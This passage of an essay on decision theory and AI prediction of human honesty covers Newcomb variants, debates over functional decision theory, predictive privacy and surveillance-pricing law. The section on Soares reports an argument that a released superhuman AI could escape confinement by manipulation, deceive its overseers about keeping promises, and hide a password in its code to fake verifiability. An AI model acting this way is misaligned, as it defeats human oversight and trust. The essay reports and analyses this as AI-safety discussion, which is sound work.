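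- Expected causal gain from taking one box: ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500.

CDT therefore recommends taking one box. In the aid report example, the same reasoning favours the true report by ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $1,000, or $4,500.

The argument works only if the simulation cares what happens to the real person, because the simulation will probably stop existing soon after it chooses. Someone who cared only about herself should assume she is real and take both boxes. Neal finds such selfishness bizarre, given that the simulation and the real person think almost identically and neither knows which she is. Still, the argument adds an assumption to the aid report example, where the applicant cares only about money. She must now care about money that may go to somebody else.

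If the simulations are unreliable, the predictor might run several and go with the majority, and then the best choice can be partly random. Suppose there are three simulations and all of them would take one box. If one took both boxes instead, the majority would stay the same and the million would still be there. Since any copy might be the real person, each should occasionally take both boxes. If all the copies did this often, however, the majority would sometimes change and the million would be lost. On Neal's figures, the best policy is to take both boxes about once in 6,000 times, which is worth eight cents more on average than always taking one. In the aid report example, where the grant is only ten times the gain from lying, the best policy under his formula is to lie about once in 59 times, which adds about $8. The copies have to randomise independently, and the AI must not be able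 to foresee the results.

For a superhuman predictor, CDT's advice depends on how the AI makes its forecast as well as on how often it is right. Suppose an AI combined thousands of facts about the applicant and was right 90% of the time. Once it had decided, she would have no causal reason to tell the truth. She would have such a reason if the AI reached 99.99% by running a conscious copy of her, because she might be that copy. This conclusion assumes functionalism. Neal says that if simulations have no experiences, a person who has experiences knows she isn't one and should treat the forecast like any other statistical prediction.

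Neal's claim that near-perfect accuracy requires simulation is less convincing for honesty than for choosing boxes. Many people would file a true report without hesitation, and an AI could perhaps forecast them almost perfectly from their past conduct. Neal also leaves open whether a model could be more detailed than mere statistics without being detailed enough to be conscious. If such models are possible, functional decision theory (FDT) would recommend honesty toward an AI that used one, but CDT would not.

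### Schwarz and MacAskill on functional decision theory

FDT has its own trouble with predictors that rely on statistics. MacAskill imagines one that knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. This predictor doesn't run or model anyone's decision procedure, so FDT seems to recommend taking both boxes, even though the appeal of one-boxing was a large part of the motive for the theory. Abram Demski, who works on theories of this kind, replied in the comments that taking both boxes may be reasonable against such a crude predictor. He also suggested that if something in a Scottish childhood shapes how Scots decide, imagining one Scot deciding differently may mean imagining some of the others deciding differently too.

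Both critics object to judging an act by how well the people disposed to do it fare. *On Functional Decision Theory* grew out of Schwarz's referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal. The journal rejected the paper, but Levinstein and Soares (2020) later presented the theory in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, published in the *Journal of Philosophy*. Schwarz describes someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. Functional decision theory (FDT) recommends refusing, because blackmailers rarely threaten people they expect to refuse. Schwarz calls this insane, because the blackmailer has already made the threat, so it is too late to avoid it.

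In MacAskill's more extreme example, a person must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left-hand box is free, but a long-dead predictor put a bomb in it if she expected the person to choose the right. She made only one error in a trillion trillion predictions. The person can see the bomb, but FDT still recommends taking the left-hand box, although the person would burn to death to save $100.

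Demski defends the recommendation by appealing to the odds before the prediction is made. Nearly all people who would take the left-hand box find no bomb there and save $100. He compares objecting to the rare case in which someone burns to objecting to a good bet because it lost. The critics think those odds are irrelevant to someone who is looking at a bomb. Schwarz concedes that, in the blackmail case, neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts.

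Critics also reject the claim that followers of FDT do better overall. MacAskill points out that this depends on the world they live in, and that nobody would want their daughter to follow FDT in a world that burned its followers at the stake. Yudkowsky and Soares set such cases aside as unfair. Schwarz replies that their test of fairness assumes FDT's own idea of dependence. A causal theorist could call Newcomb's problem unfair too, since the payoff depends on the contents of the box, which the chooser can't control. Demski agrees that the paper should have defined fairness properly, but argues that people following CDT or EDT would, by their own standards, choose to follow FDT in many later problems. A causal theorist can accept much of this, because it is the argument for binding oneself in advance.

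Critics also make a more technical objection, that FDT requires people to suppose things that are logically impossible. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a contradiction. Schwarz says that if FDT in fact recommends one box, then supposing it had recommended two would let us infer that the opaque box would have been empty, and equally that it would have contained a round square. He asks why people shouldn't instead suppose that they are the kind of person who takes both boxes, which is possible. Demski points to mathematical work on uncertainty about logical facts, and to simplified models in which suppositions like FDT's have a definite meaning. He also argued at first that CDT faces the same problem because physics is mathematics, but he later withdrew that argument. This objection remains the hardest for FDT to answer until somebody extends the simplified models to realistic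 cases.

MacAskill also thinks that FDT's advice changes too abruptly. Suppose some physical trait makes people likely to take one box and causes the money to be in the box. FDT recommends taking both boxes if the trait puts the money there directly, but only one if a predictor inspects the trait and fills the box accordingly. If we keep simplifying the predictor until it is only a mechanism, some tiny change along the way must reverse the advice. Demski replies that any theory based on expected value reverses its advice when one option overtakes another.

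His reply succeeds if dependence comes in degrees. In the aid report example, FDT switches from recommending the truth to recommending a lie at the point where the applicant's way of deciding shifts the chance of approval by ten percentage points, and there the two reports are equally good. But if the AI either models her decision or doesn't, a tiny change could take the true report from being worth thousands of dollars more than the false one to being worth $1,000 less, and MacAskill's objection would stand.

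### Becoming honest early

Schwarz says that if he wanted to design a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build one that followed CDT and cared about what happens to others. A blackmail victim with enough pride will refuse to pay even without following FDT. Similarly, if the applicant would mind lying more than she would enjoy the $1,000, CDT recommends telling the truth, however accurate the predictor is.

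MacAskill proposes applying CDT to people's characters as well as to their acts. In the aid programme, lying might then be the right act for someone who cares only about money, even though an honest person is still the right kind of person for her to be. This is especially likely if others can read her character, or if her opportunities depend on her past behaviour.

Followers of FDT also want an honest character, for their own reasons, so both sides can give the same practical advice to anyone the AI has not yet assessed, which is to become honest early. Nobody is likely to tell people when the AI forms its view of them, and it may rely on records that are years old. The timing matters more under CDT. An applicant who follows FDT has reason to tell the truth even if she first thinks about it with the form in front of her, provided the AI modelled how she would decide. Under CDT, unless she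 might be the simulation, it is then too late for her to influence that forecast, and she can only hope to improve the next one.

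## The view that a superhuman AI would have no reason to reward human honesty

Becoming honest early helps the applicant only if the AI treats honest people better than liars, as the aid report example stipulates. Soares argues in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* that an advanced AI with goals of its own would share nothing with people unless it gained by doing so. He thinks people are wrong to infer from the case for one-boxing that agents following functional decision theory (FDT) are friendly. He is writing about humanity's share of the universe, but his reasoning also applies to smaller rewards, such as those for honesty.

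### When an agent following FDT takes both boxes

Soares imagines a being called Omicron, who puts $1,000,000 in one box and $1,000 in another, whatever the chooser will do. Someone following FDT takes both boxes and leaves with $1,001,000. Giving up the $1,000 would gain them nothing, because Omicron, unlike Newcomb's predictor, doesn't withhold the $1,000,000 from people it expects to take both boxes.

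Soares makes the same point with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Two agents following FDT may cooperate if each one's choice depends on the other's. An agent following FDT betrays a rock with "cooperate" written on it, since the rock will cooperate regardless. Soares allows an exception for an agent that expects most of its opponents to punish it for exploiting rocks, but he doubts that such opponents control much of the universe's wealth.

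### Why people can't hold the AI to a bargain

Suppose people have locked up an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. They offer to release it if it will later spend half the universe's resources on what people want. Soares expects that a superhuman AI would manipulate its way out, but he sets this aside. Once the AI is free, nobody can force it to share the resources, so an AI following causal decision theory (CDT) would keep everything. An AI following functional decision theory (FDT) might share them, just as it would pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, but only if the people releasing it could foresee whether it would share.

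In Soares's example, the humans can't tell a faithful AI from a deceiver. They inspect the AI's workings, put the chance that it will keep its promise of half the universe at 50%, and release it because an expected quarter of the universe seems better than anything they would get from the next AI. They would have released a deceiver for the same reason. A faithful AI ends up with half the universe and a deceiver with all of it, so the AI gains nothing by being faithful.

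Let h be the chance that people release an AI that would keep its word, and t the chance that they release one that would not. If the AI promises people a share s of everything in return for its release, it does better by being the kind that keeps its word only when h × (1 − s) is greater than t. For a half share, people must be more than twice as likely to release an AI that would keep its word as one that would not. If people can't tell the two apart, h equals t, and the AI has nothing to gain from keeping its word, however small the share.

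An AI in this position has an incentive to let people verify its good faith, but it would gain more by only appearing to let them. Soares suggests that it could hide a password in a part of its code that people don't understand, and keep its word only with parties who can find it. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares such an AI to a used-car salesman who is honest only with mechanics. Suppose a working car is worth $10,000 to a buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the price is $8,000. A buyer picking cars at random should pay if more than 80% of them work. But a salesman who notices that the buyer can't tell which cars work will bring out a broken one, so knowing the overall percentage doesn't help the buyer.

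Studying decision theory wouldn't help a human bargain with a superhuman AI. *Four levels of understanding decision theory* separates understanding a theory from being able to act on it, which takes an accurate model of the other party and a way to make one's own decisions readable to them. A superhuman predictor would be able to read the human's decisions without any effort from the human, but this wouldn't help the human model the AI. Soares adds that anyone who could read an AI well enough to bargain with it would hardly need to, because they could use the same skill to build an AI that helped people unconditionally.

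### What this means for an honest applicant

Suppose the AI running the aid programme now has its own goals. A true report is worth $40,000 to it and a false one is worth nothing. It announces that it will grant $10,000 to everyone it expects to report truthfully, and its forecasts are perfect. If the applicant believes the announcement, she has a 90% chance of telling the truth, compared with 30% if she knows that the AI won't pay.

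| What the AI does | Chance of a true report | AI's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Pays honest applicants | 90% | $27,000 |
| Pays nobody, and she can tell | 30% | $12,000 |
| Pays nobody, and she can't tell | 90% | $36,000 |

The AI gains $15,000 by paying honest applicants if an applicant can see what it will do, but it gains $9,000 by keeping the money if she can't. With these figures, the AI has a reason to pay only if refusing would lower the chance of a true report below 67.5%. An applicant who can't see what the AI will do gets nothing even if it predicts her perfectly, because her report doesn't depend on what it actually does.

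An applicant who follows FDT and suspects that the AI pays nobody has no reason to be honest. Such an AI is like Omicron with an empty box, so she should lie and take the $1,000.

A human's honesty might also be of no use to the AI. If the AI can foresee whether her report will be true, it may already know most of what a true report would tell it. It would then have no reason to reward honesty, even if she could inspect its every calculation. Better prediction could therefore make it easier for the AI to reward honesty while giving it less reason to do so.

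### AI systems built to reward honesty

Soares's argument has little force against a lender's AI system that offers better terms to applicants it predicts will be truthful. The system doesn't need to gain anything by doing so, because it follows the instructions of a lender that wants borrowers who will repay. Borrowers can't inspect the system, but an auditor could compare its decisions with the lender's stated rule without having to work out what a future superintelligence would do once it was free of human control.

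An AI trained to value honesty is a harder case. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* accepts that weaker AIs may keep deals, especially if training has made them talk like honourable people. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this to change as an AI becomes superintelligent, and they compare its earlier promises to those an adult made at the age of four. They think evolution could more easily produce a general distaste for cheating than a sense of exactly when reputation matters, so people keep promises even when they could safely break them. AI training need not produce the same distaste.

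Soares also worries that if the people labelling reports for training sometimes mark a convincing lie as honest, the AI may learn to reward whatever they would find convincing. One commenter objected that a superintelligence would know what the labellers meant. The reply in the thread was that it might still have learned from the labels to pursue something else. Soares's game theory can't settle whether trained honesty survives large gains in ability, which is an empirical question. His argument applies most directly to an AI that pursues goals nobody intended.

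### Replies to Soares

Even a selfish AI has a reason to pay honest people while it still needs them. At the figures above, it gains $9,000 by cheating one applicant but loses $15,000 on each later applicant who knows it won't pay. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, argues that CDT is enough when a commitment influences what others predict. For example, a job candidate who resolves to be bold seems more confident in the interview and impresses the interviewer. The same reasoning applies to an applicant who becomes honest early, and to an AI that pays reliably so that people will expect it to pay.

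DiGiovanni doesn't extend this to cases without such influence, saying in the comments that competition favours agents whom others treat better after observing them, not agents who make sacrifices that would have helped only if someone had been watching. This explains how the applicant could earn a reward under CDT, but it still assumes that the AI has something to gain by responding well to honest people.

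In their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares answer the appeal to reputation by pointing out that some dealings have a last round. European powers broke treaties with Native American tribes once the tribes could no longer resist. Yudkowsky and Soares also concede that some rulers rewarded even foreign supporters generously. An AI would have to protect its reputation if it depended on a steady supply of truthful reports, but not if it could take whatever it wanted. Its dependence on humans therefore seems a better guide than its intelligence to whether it would have reason to reward honesty.

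In the first comment on Soares's essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agrees that decision theory won't win humanity a large share of the universe, but thinks a misaligned AI is somewhat likely to spend between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources on what living people want. He adds that such an AI might still kill hundreds of millions of people in a conflict. The condition for a bargain is easier to meet when the share is small. If the share is a millionth, people need only be very slightly more likely to release a faithful AI than a deceptive one.

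Soares thinks they would fail even this test. He puts a single star system at about one part in 10<sup>24</sup> of the reachable universe, and argues that a superintelligence could reduce its doubt that the people releasing it had been guessing to that same fraction. This would take about as much evidence as 75 coin tosses provide, and the AI could study their brains and see where they had failed to look. People may well be better than chance at approving safe AIs in general, but this AI would care whether their decision about it depended on what it would later do. A commenter on the essay concludes that small bargains would work if people were impossible to manipulate and could fully understand the AI, but admits that these are massive assumptions.

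Other replies look for somebody else to reward the AI for being kind. Humans in other branches of a quantum multiverse, where alignment succeeded, might trade with it. Or it might suspect that it is in a simulation whose makers will reward good behaviour. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* traces this idea to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson. Soares guesses that the AI would lose more than it gained from trade between branches, and says that it could recognise the real world because far more computing resources would be available there. He also considers a promise by humans to run many later copies of the AI and reward them for kindness, so that it can't tell which copy it is. If the AI gave people half the universe and they used 1% of the universe to make paperclips in return, it would end up with 51%, compared with 100% if it kept everything.

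Even if one of these replies succeeds, it gives people little reason to be honest. An AI that spared humanity for the sake of a distant trading partner would probably spare liars too. The applicant needs an AI that gives more to honest people, and the reply about reputation comes closest to describing one.

### Reliance without trust

The AI can act on its forecast of the applicant without trusting her. Philosophers commonly hold that to rely on someone is to plan on the supposition that they will act in a certain way, and that trust involves something more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* sets out three influential accounts of the difference:

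- Annette Baier held that to trust people is to rely on their goodwill. Trust can therefore end in betrayal, while mere reliance can end only in disappointment, as when an alarm clock breaks.
- Richard Holton pointed out that a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting her. For Holton, trusting means treating someone as a person responsible for their actions, and being ready to feel betrayed if they let you down.
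- Russell Hardin based trustworthiness on self-interest. A trustworthy person wants a relationship to continue and so makes the other party's interests part of their own. Critics object that this describes only reliability, since someone might treat another person well for an ugly reason.

An AI that can accurately forecast what the applicant will do can rely on her the way people trust ice to hold their weight. Faulkner, in *Testimony and Trust*, calls this the predictive sense of trust. It doesn't require the AI to think well of her. If she unexpectedly lies, the AI's forecast was wrong, but she hasn't betrayed its trust.

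The applicant can't predict the AI as well as it can predict her. The AI can choose whether to make the grant and she can't monitor it, so she has to trust it to count on the grant. On Baier's account, she needs grounds to believe that it has goodwill toward her. On Hardin's account, it must have an interest in continuing to deal with her, and Soares's paperclip maximiser would have none once it was free. On Holton's account, she must be able to treat it as responsible for what it does, which is doubtful for today's systems. When a lender runs the AI, she can trust the lender and merely rely on the software.

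If she badly needs the money, she might also decide to act as though the AI will pay. *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* observes that reliance, unlike trust, responds to practical reasons of this kind. Her need may make the gamble sensible, but it isn't evidence that the AI will keep its word.

Lying often betrays someone's trust, but this familiar reason for honesty seems not to apply if the AI never trusted the person. Yudkowsky and Soares still think that people should deal honestly with AIs. In mid-2024, ChatGPT sometimes gave more thorough answers to users who promised it $2,000, and some people considered such promises ordinary prompt engineering. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* condemns making them without intending to pay, although it says ChatGPT probably isn't sentient. It holds that people owe fair dealing to anything capable of making a deal with them. On this view,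 people who expect an AI to break its word later should refuse the deal rather than accept it and cheat first.

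## The view that people should stay hard to predict

On the fourth view, people should make their choices hard to predict, because anyone who can predict a person's choices can exploit that person. An AI may have good reason to make such predictions even if it has no reason to reward honest people. Matching pennies is the simplest game in which a predictable player can be exploited.

### Matching pennies against a predictor

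An AI writes down "heads" or "tails", and a person picks a side without seeing what it wrote. If the two match, she pays the AI $1. If they differ, the AI pays her $1. If the AI predicts correctly with probability p, she loses an average of 2p − 1 dollars a round, which is 20 cents when p is 0.6 and 80 cents when p is 0.9. If she chooses at random in a way that the AI can't foresee, p is 0.5 whatever the AI writes, and she loses nothing on average.

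The same randomness would cost her money in the aid report example. Suppose she flipped a coin to decide whether to report truthfully, and the AI, unable to foresee the result, approved her half the time. She would expect $5,500, compared with $9,000 for an honest applicant when the AI is right 90% of the time. Whether being predictable benefits someone depends on what the predictor does with its forecast.

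Decision theories disagree about how much unpredictability is worth. Suppose a player picks heads or tails, winning a dollar if the AI predicted the other side and losing a dollar if it predicted hers. The AI is right 90% of the time whichever side she picks, but for 10 cents she can buy a coin toss that it can't foresee. Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends buying the toss, because she then expects to lose 10 cents instead of 80. So does functional decision theory (FDT), if the AI models how she decides. Causal decision theory (CDT) never recommends buying it. If q is her probability that the AI predicted heads, picking heads is worth 1 − 2q dollars and picking tails 2q − 1, so at least one of them is worth zero or more, while the toss is worth minus 10 cents. Arif Ahmed's *Dicing with Death* (2014) uses a similar case to argue against CDT. Neal replied to Ahmed's betting case that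 someone following CDT would waver until their choice was close to random, but that reply helps here only if the AI can't foresee how the wavering ends.

### Why people randomise badly

People who try to choose at random without any aid leave patterns. They switch between heads and tails too often, because a long run of either looks wrong to them, and they react to the last result, for instance by repeating a choice that won. In the 1950s David Hagelbarger, an engineer at Bell Labs, built a machine with a tiny memory that exploited such habits. It recorded what its opponent did after each recent combination of wins, losses and repeated choices, and guessed at random when it had found no steady habit. It won 5,218 of 9,795 rounds against human players, or 53%. With $1 bets, the players would have lost about 6.5 cents a round on average.

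Tossing a real coin solves the problem if the person accepts the result of each toss. If she tosses a second time whenever the first toss is tails, she ends up with heads three times in four, and an AI that always predicts heads wins an average of 50 cents a round from her.

Randomising also suits only choices where a person doesn't much mind which option she gets. She can't toss a coin to decide her state of health or the most she would pay for a flight home. To keep an AI from exploiting those facts, she has to stop it from learning them or from using them.

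### Predictive privacy and obfuscation

People who say nothing about themselves may still be predictable, because an algorithm can guess things about a person by comparing her with many others. The philosopher Mühlhoff (2023) stresses in *Predictive privacy* that the other people's data can even be anonymous. In *The Predictive Privacy Project*, he argues that privacy should extend to such guesses. On his definition, a company violates someone's predictive privacy when it predicts sensitive information about her without her knowledge and against her will.

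Suppose 10,000 volunteers tell a company about their health and let it record how they use their phones. The company can then estimate the health of anyone whose phone use it can see, including people who refused to answer questions about their health. Mühlhoff treats data protection as a collective problem because some people's consent can expose others who didn't consent.

In their book *Obfuscation* (2015), Finn Brunton and Helen Nissenbaum recommend that people defend themselves by deliberately adding ambiguous or misleading information to the data that others collect. Nissenbaum and the programmer Daniel Howe made a browser extension, TrackMeNot, that hides a user's real searches among automatic ones. Shoppers do something similar when they swap loyalty cards. Brunton and Nissenbaum's advice is for people who can't realistically avoid observation and don't know what the observer does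 with the results.

Decoys work only while the observer can't tell them from real activity. In 2010 the computer scientists Sai Teja Peddinti and Nitesh Saxena showed that ordinary machine-learning classifiers could pick out many of the real searches among TrackMeNot's decoys. People would need obfuscation most against a superhuman predictor, but such a predictor would presumably be much better at spotting decoys, so obfuscation looks like a weak defence against it.

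### Limits on inferences and automated decisions

A legal rule could require whoever makes a prediction about someone to justify it. Wachter and Mittelstadt (2018), in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, note that Facebook may be able to infer users' political opinions, and that other companies have used Facebook data to decide who is eligible for a loan. They propose a new right covering "high risk" inferences, which damage someone's privacy or reputation, or are hard to verify but used for important decisions. A company would have to justify its choice of data beforehand, explain why the inference was relevant to the decision, and show that its methods were reliable. People could challenge the inference afterwards.

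A superhuman predictor would easily pass the reliability test, but no level of accuracy would settle the harder question of whether an aid programme should judge applicants by, say, their private messages.

Existing EU law is narrower. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can count as an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on the score.

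An applicant to an EU aid programme could therefore probably get a human to review the refusal of her application. Suppose the reviewer is right about applicants' honesty 60% of the time, the AI is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the AI will be right six times out of seven, so a reviewer who overrules it will usually be wrong. Article 22 also doesn't stop the AI from making the forecast. The article may change, because the European Commission included it in a package of proposed GDPR amendments in 2025. Member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

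### Prices set from personal data

A seller that can predict the most a customer would pay can charge that amount. Many American lawmakers call the use of personal data to set individual prices "surveillance pricing". *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (FPF, 2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, counts more than 100 state and federal bills on data-driven pricing in 2026. The US has no general federal ban, but several states and cities have acted.

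| Place | What the ban covers | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland | Using personal data to raise food prices, in larger food shops and delivery services | In force since October 1, 2026 |
| Connecticut | Personalised prices from retailers and food delivery services | Takes effect February 1, 2027 |
| New Jersey | Personalised prices for groceries and many household goods | Takes effect August 1, 2027 |
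| New York City | Personalised prices from retailers and other businesses | Council passed it on November 12, 2026 |
| New York State | Most surveillance pricing | Governor still undecided on November 19, 2026 |
| California | Personalised prices from retailers | Missed its final vote on August 31, 2026 |

A 2025 New York State law requires businesses to disclose personalised pricing. The state's new bill would allow penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $20,000 for each later one, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2026). Novak (2026) reports in *California's Surveillance Pricing Bill Misses Deadline to Advance to Gov. Newsom's Desk* that California's bill passed both chambers but did not return to the Assembly in time. Seattle enacted a ban in October.

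People widely suspect grocers, airlines and ride-sharing companies of surveillance pricing, and lawmakers are moving to ban it, but public evidence of the practice is limited (Smalley, *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, 2026). One San Francisco news outlet found it could get lower prices for the same New York hotel rooms by making its browser appear to be in Phoenix or the Midwest, a small success for obfuscation. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission ordered nine companies, including Delta, Uber and Walmart, to explain how they use personal data to set prices and pay (Smalley, *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay*, 2026).

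EU law already requires sellers to tell consumers when they have personalised a price by automated means. On November 11, 2026, the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, whose Article 13 would ban harmful personalised pricing based on profiling when the seller knows "with reasonable certainty" that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out that sellers would not have to collect extra data to find out. The ban would therefore protect only people whose vulnerability the seller had already noticed. Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions on the draft.

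### How silence unravels

The main objection to opacity is that it may not last if other people can gain by giving it up. Peppet (2011), in *Unraveling Privacy*, argues that people with clean medical records and good credit scores will want to reveal them to get better terms. Disclosure then becomes hard for everyone else to refuse, even though it is formally voluntary, because silence starts to look like an admission of a bad record.

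Suppose four applicants differ in how likely they are to file a true report: Ana 90%, Ben 70%, Carla 50% and Dan 30%. The programme pays $100 per percentage point. Applicants can open their records to the AI, which then sees their exact percentage, and the programme pays them on that basis. It pays everyone else according to the average of those who stay closed.

| Still closed | Average reliability | Pay for each closed applicant | Next to open |
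|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Carla, Dan | 60% | $6,000 | Ana, for $9,000 |
| Ben, Carla, Dan | 50% | $5,000 | Ben, for $7,000 |
| Carla, Dan | 40% | $4,000 | Carla, for $5,000 |
| Dan | 30% | $3,000 | Nobody |

Dan's records are still closed, but the AI infers how reliable he is from his silence. The programme pays out $24,000 at every stage, so opening records has only moved money from Carla and Dan to Ana and Ben. By Mühlhoff's argument, Dan's position is worse outside the example, because everyone who opens their records gives the AI another case to learn from. It may then be able to estimate Dan's reliability from whatever it can see of him, without interpreting his silence.

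### What can stop the unraveling

Unraveling can stop early if disclosure takes effort and privacy from the people who open up. Suppose each applicant values that loss at $1,500. Ana still opens and is left with $7,500. Ben then opens as well, because $5,500 is better than the $5,000 he would get by staying closed with Carla and Dan. Carla stays closed, since she would lose $1,500 to gain $1,000. Ben ends up with less than the $6,000 he had when everybody was closed, but he can't get that amount once Ana has opened. Staying closed also counts less against a person when some people have no records to show and the AI can't tell them from those who refuse.

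A rule against asking for the records does little by itself, because Ana will volunteer hers. The law has to stop her from proving her reliability, or stop the programme from acting on the proof. Secret ballots take the first approach, since a voter can tell a vote-buyer how she voted but can't prove it, so her silence reveals nothing. The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 takes the second approach. It bars health insurers and employers from basing decisions on genetic information, and also restricts their requests for it.

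If the law barred the aid programme from using its forecasts, all four applicants would get $6,000, and Ana and Ben would in effect subsidise the other two. That seems fair when people differ in their genes, which nobody chooses, but it is harder to defend when they differ in honesty. A programme that ignores forecasts of honesty no longer rewards honesty, which removes the reason to be honest that the first view relies on.

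The new pricing laws mostly restrict how sellers use personal data, but they still allow unraveling to begin. Maryland lets sellers offer a special price to customers who agree to provide personal data, and FPF lists exceptions for opt-in loyalty programmes in all three states' laws. If enough people accept, a shop can raise the ordinary price, and customers who value their privacy will have to pay it. Banning such discounts would be unpopular. *Tish James vs. The Business Council on surveillance pricing* (Clark, 2026) reports that New York's Business Council opposes the state bill because, in its view, the bill would prevent some discounts based on personal data. The attorney general's office disputes that interpretation.

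### Declining to be modelled without lying

Honesty makes a person predictable in only one respect. An AI that knows the applicant will report truthfully still doesn't know what the truth is. She can refuse to share her messages, or flip a coin to choose her moves in matching pennies, and tell the AI so without saying anything false.

Obfuscation is less clearly honest. A decoy search is meant to give the observer a false picture, even though it isn't a statement to anyone. Brunton and Nissenbaum take the charge of dishonesty seriously, but argue that a good purpose and the observer's much greater power can justify obfuscation. Those reasons may excuse the decoys, but the decoys are still meant to mislead, so someone who wants an AI to trust her word has reason to prefer an open refusal.

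Open refusals can still leak information, which is why the commenter on Christiano's post suggested refusing some harmless questions too. Suppose a tenth of applicants have something to hide about a particular question and always refuse to answer it. If everyone else refuses half the time at random, only about 18% of those who refuse have something to hide. People with nothing to hide can therefore protect the others without anyone lying, but they come under some suspicion themselves. Ana's incentives show why they may stop refusing.

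The applicant also cannot enforce her refusal alone. If the AI can model her from other people's data, she can withhold her own records without lying and still depend on the AI's operator, or the law, to stop it from acting on its guess about her.

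## How well AI predicts what one person will do

All four views assume that an AI can predict what a particular person will do, and the reverse of Newcomb's problem assumes that it can do so better than other people can. Researchers have tested this mostly with surveys and laboratory games, and the results look impressive or poor depending on what the AI has to predict. An AI may predict how people answer on average but not who will answer differently. It may predict someone's next move in a game from her last 50 moves, but not what she would do anywhere else. The aid programme needs an AI that can tell applicants apart, because an AI that makes the same prediction for everyone gives nobody a reason to be honest.

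### What an accuracy of 0.748 means

A digital twin is a language model that answers questions as a particular person would, using a detailed record of that person. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues built twins of about 1,000 people from two-hour interviews. The twins matched people's answers to a large American survey 86% as well as the people matched their own answers when they retook the survey, according to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026).

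*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports a broader test with much weaker results. It covers 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether people would share a news article or apply for a job. The participants had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences, and each person's digital twin had all of that person's answers.

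| What the model had to go on | Accuracy | Correlation with the person |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy here measures how close the twin's answers are to the person's, so a twin could score 0.748 without getting any answer exactly right. If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by a sixth of the scale and scores 0.833. Even random answers score 0.629. The 0.748 is therefore not the p in the threshold formula, which is the chance of correctly predicting which of two options someone will choose and would be 0.5 for a coin toss.

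The correlation is more informative for the aid programme. For each outcome, it measures whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that also gave higher answers. A correlation of 1 would mean the twins captured these differences perfectly, and 0 would mean they captured none of them. Peng and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.20, which they compare to the correlation between height and intelligence.

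### Averages and individuals

A model's predictions can be close to most people's answers while revealing almost nothing about any one person. Suppose people rate jazz 55 out of 100 on average, and one man rates it 80. A model that predicts 55 for everyone will be fairly close for most people and will correctly place jazz above less popular music, but its prediction for him uses no information about him.

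In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) subtracted the average answer to each question from each person's answer and tested how well language models predicted the difference. In four public datasets, the models' predictions explained between 1.8% and 10.8% of the variation in that difference. In all four, using everyone else's average answer as the prediction, with no information about the person, was more accurate than using the language model.

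This makes it harder to interpret scores that compare twins with people's own consistency. In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), Olivier Toubia and colleagues, who collected the 500 answers that Peng's twins used, reported that their twins were 71.72% accurate. People answering the same questions again were 81.72% accurate, so the twins reached about 88% of people's own consistency. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed the test, the twins reached 89.0% on this measure and the average answer alone reached 92.6%.

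Giving the model more information about a person helped a little. In the data from Peng's 19 studies, the share of individual variation explained rose from 0.10% with no information to 2.19% with demographics and 4.44% with the full record. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better than GPT-4.1. Training models further on people's answers made their predictions vary about as much as real answers in one dataset, but made the models worse at predicting who would give which answer.

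Language models fall short partly because they don't make full use of the records. An ordinary statistical regression explained 9.00% of the variation in Peng's studies, about twice as much as the language model, because the regression could learn from other participants' answers to the same question. An aid programme that never checks reports would not know which past applicants had lied, so it would lack this kind of data and would have to learn about honesty some other way.

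Wang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in September 2026 after reconstructing 12 behavioural studies. Twins could reproduce an experiment's average effect but gave little indication of which people differed from the average. The team suspected that the personal records had little to do with the questions, so they added a study of how Democrats and Republicans see each other, where a person's party is plainly relevant. Newer models and fuller records improved some results there, but not reliably enough for researchers to survey fewer people.

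Relevant data does seem to help, though. In Ahn's analysis, the question-specific tastes captured by a twin's predictions accounted for 13.4% of the individual variation on ten questions about government policy, but only 0.4% on 29 other questions. An AI with a record of someone's past honesty might therefore predict her honesty much better than these averages suggest.

### Predicting the next choice

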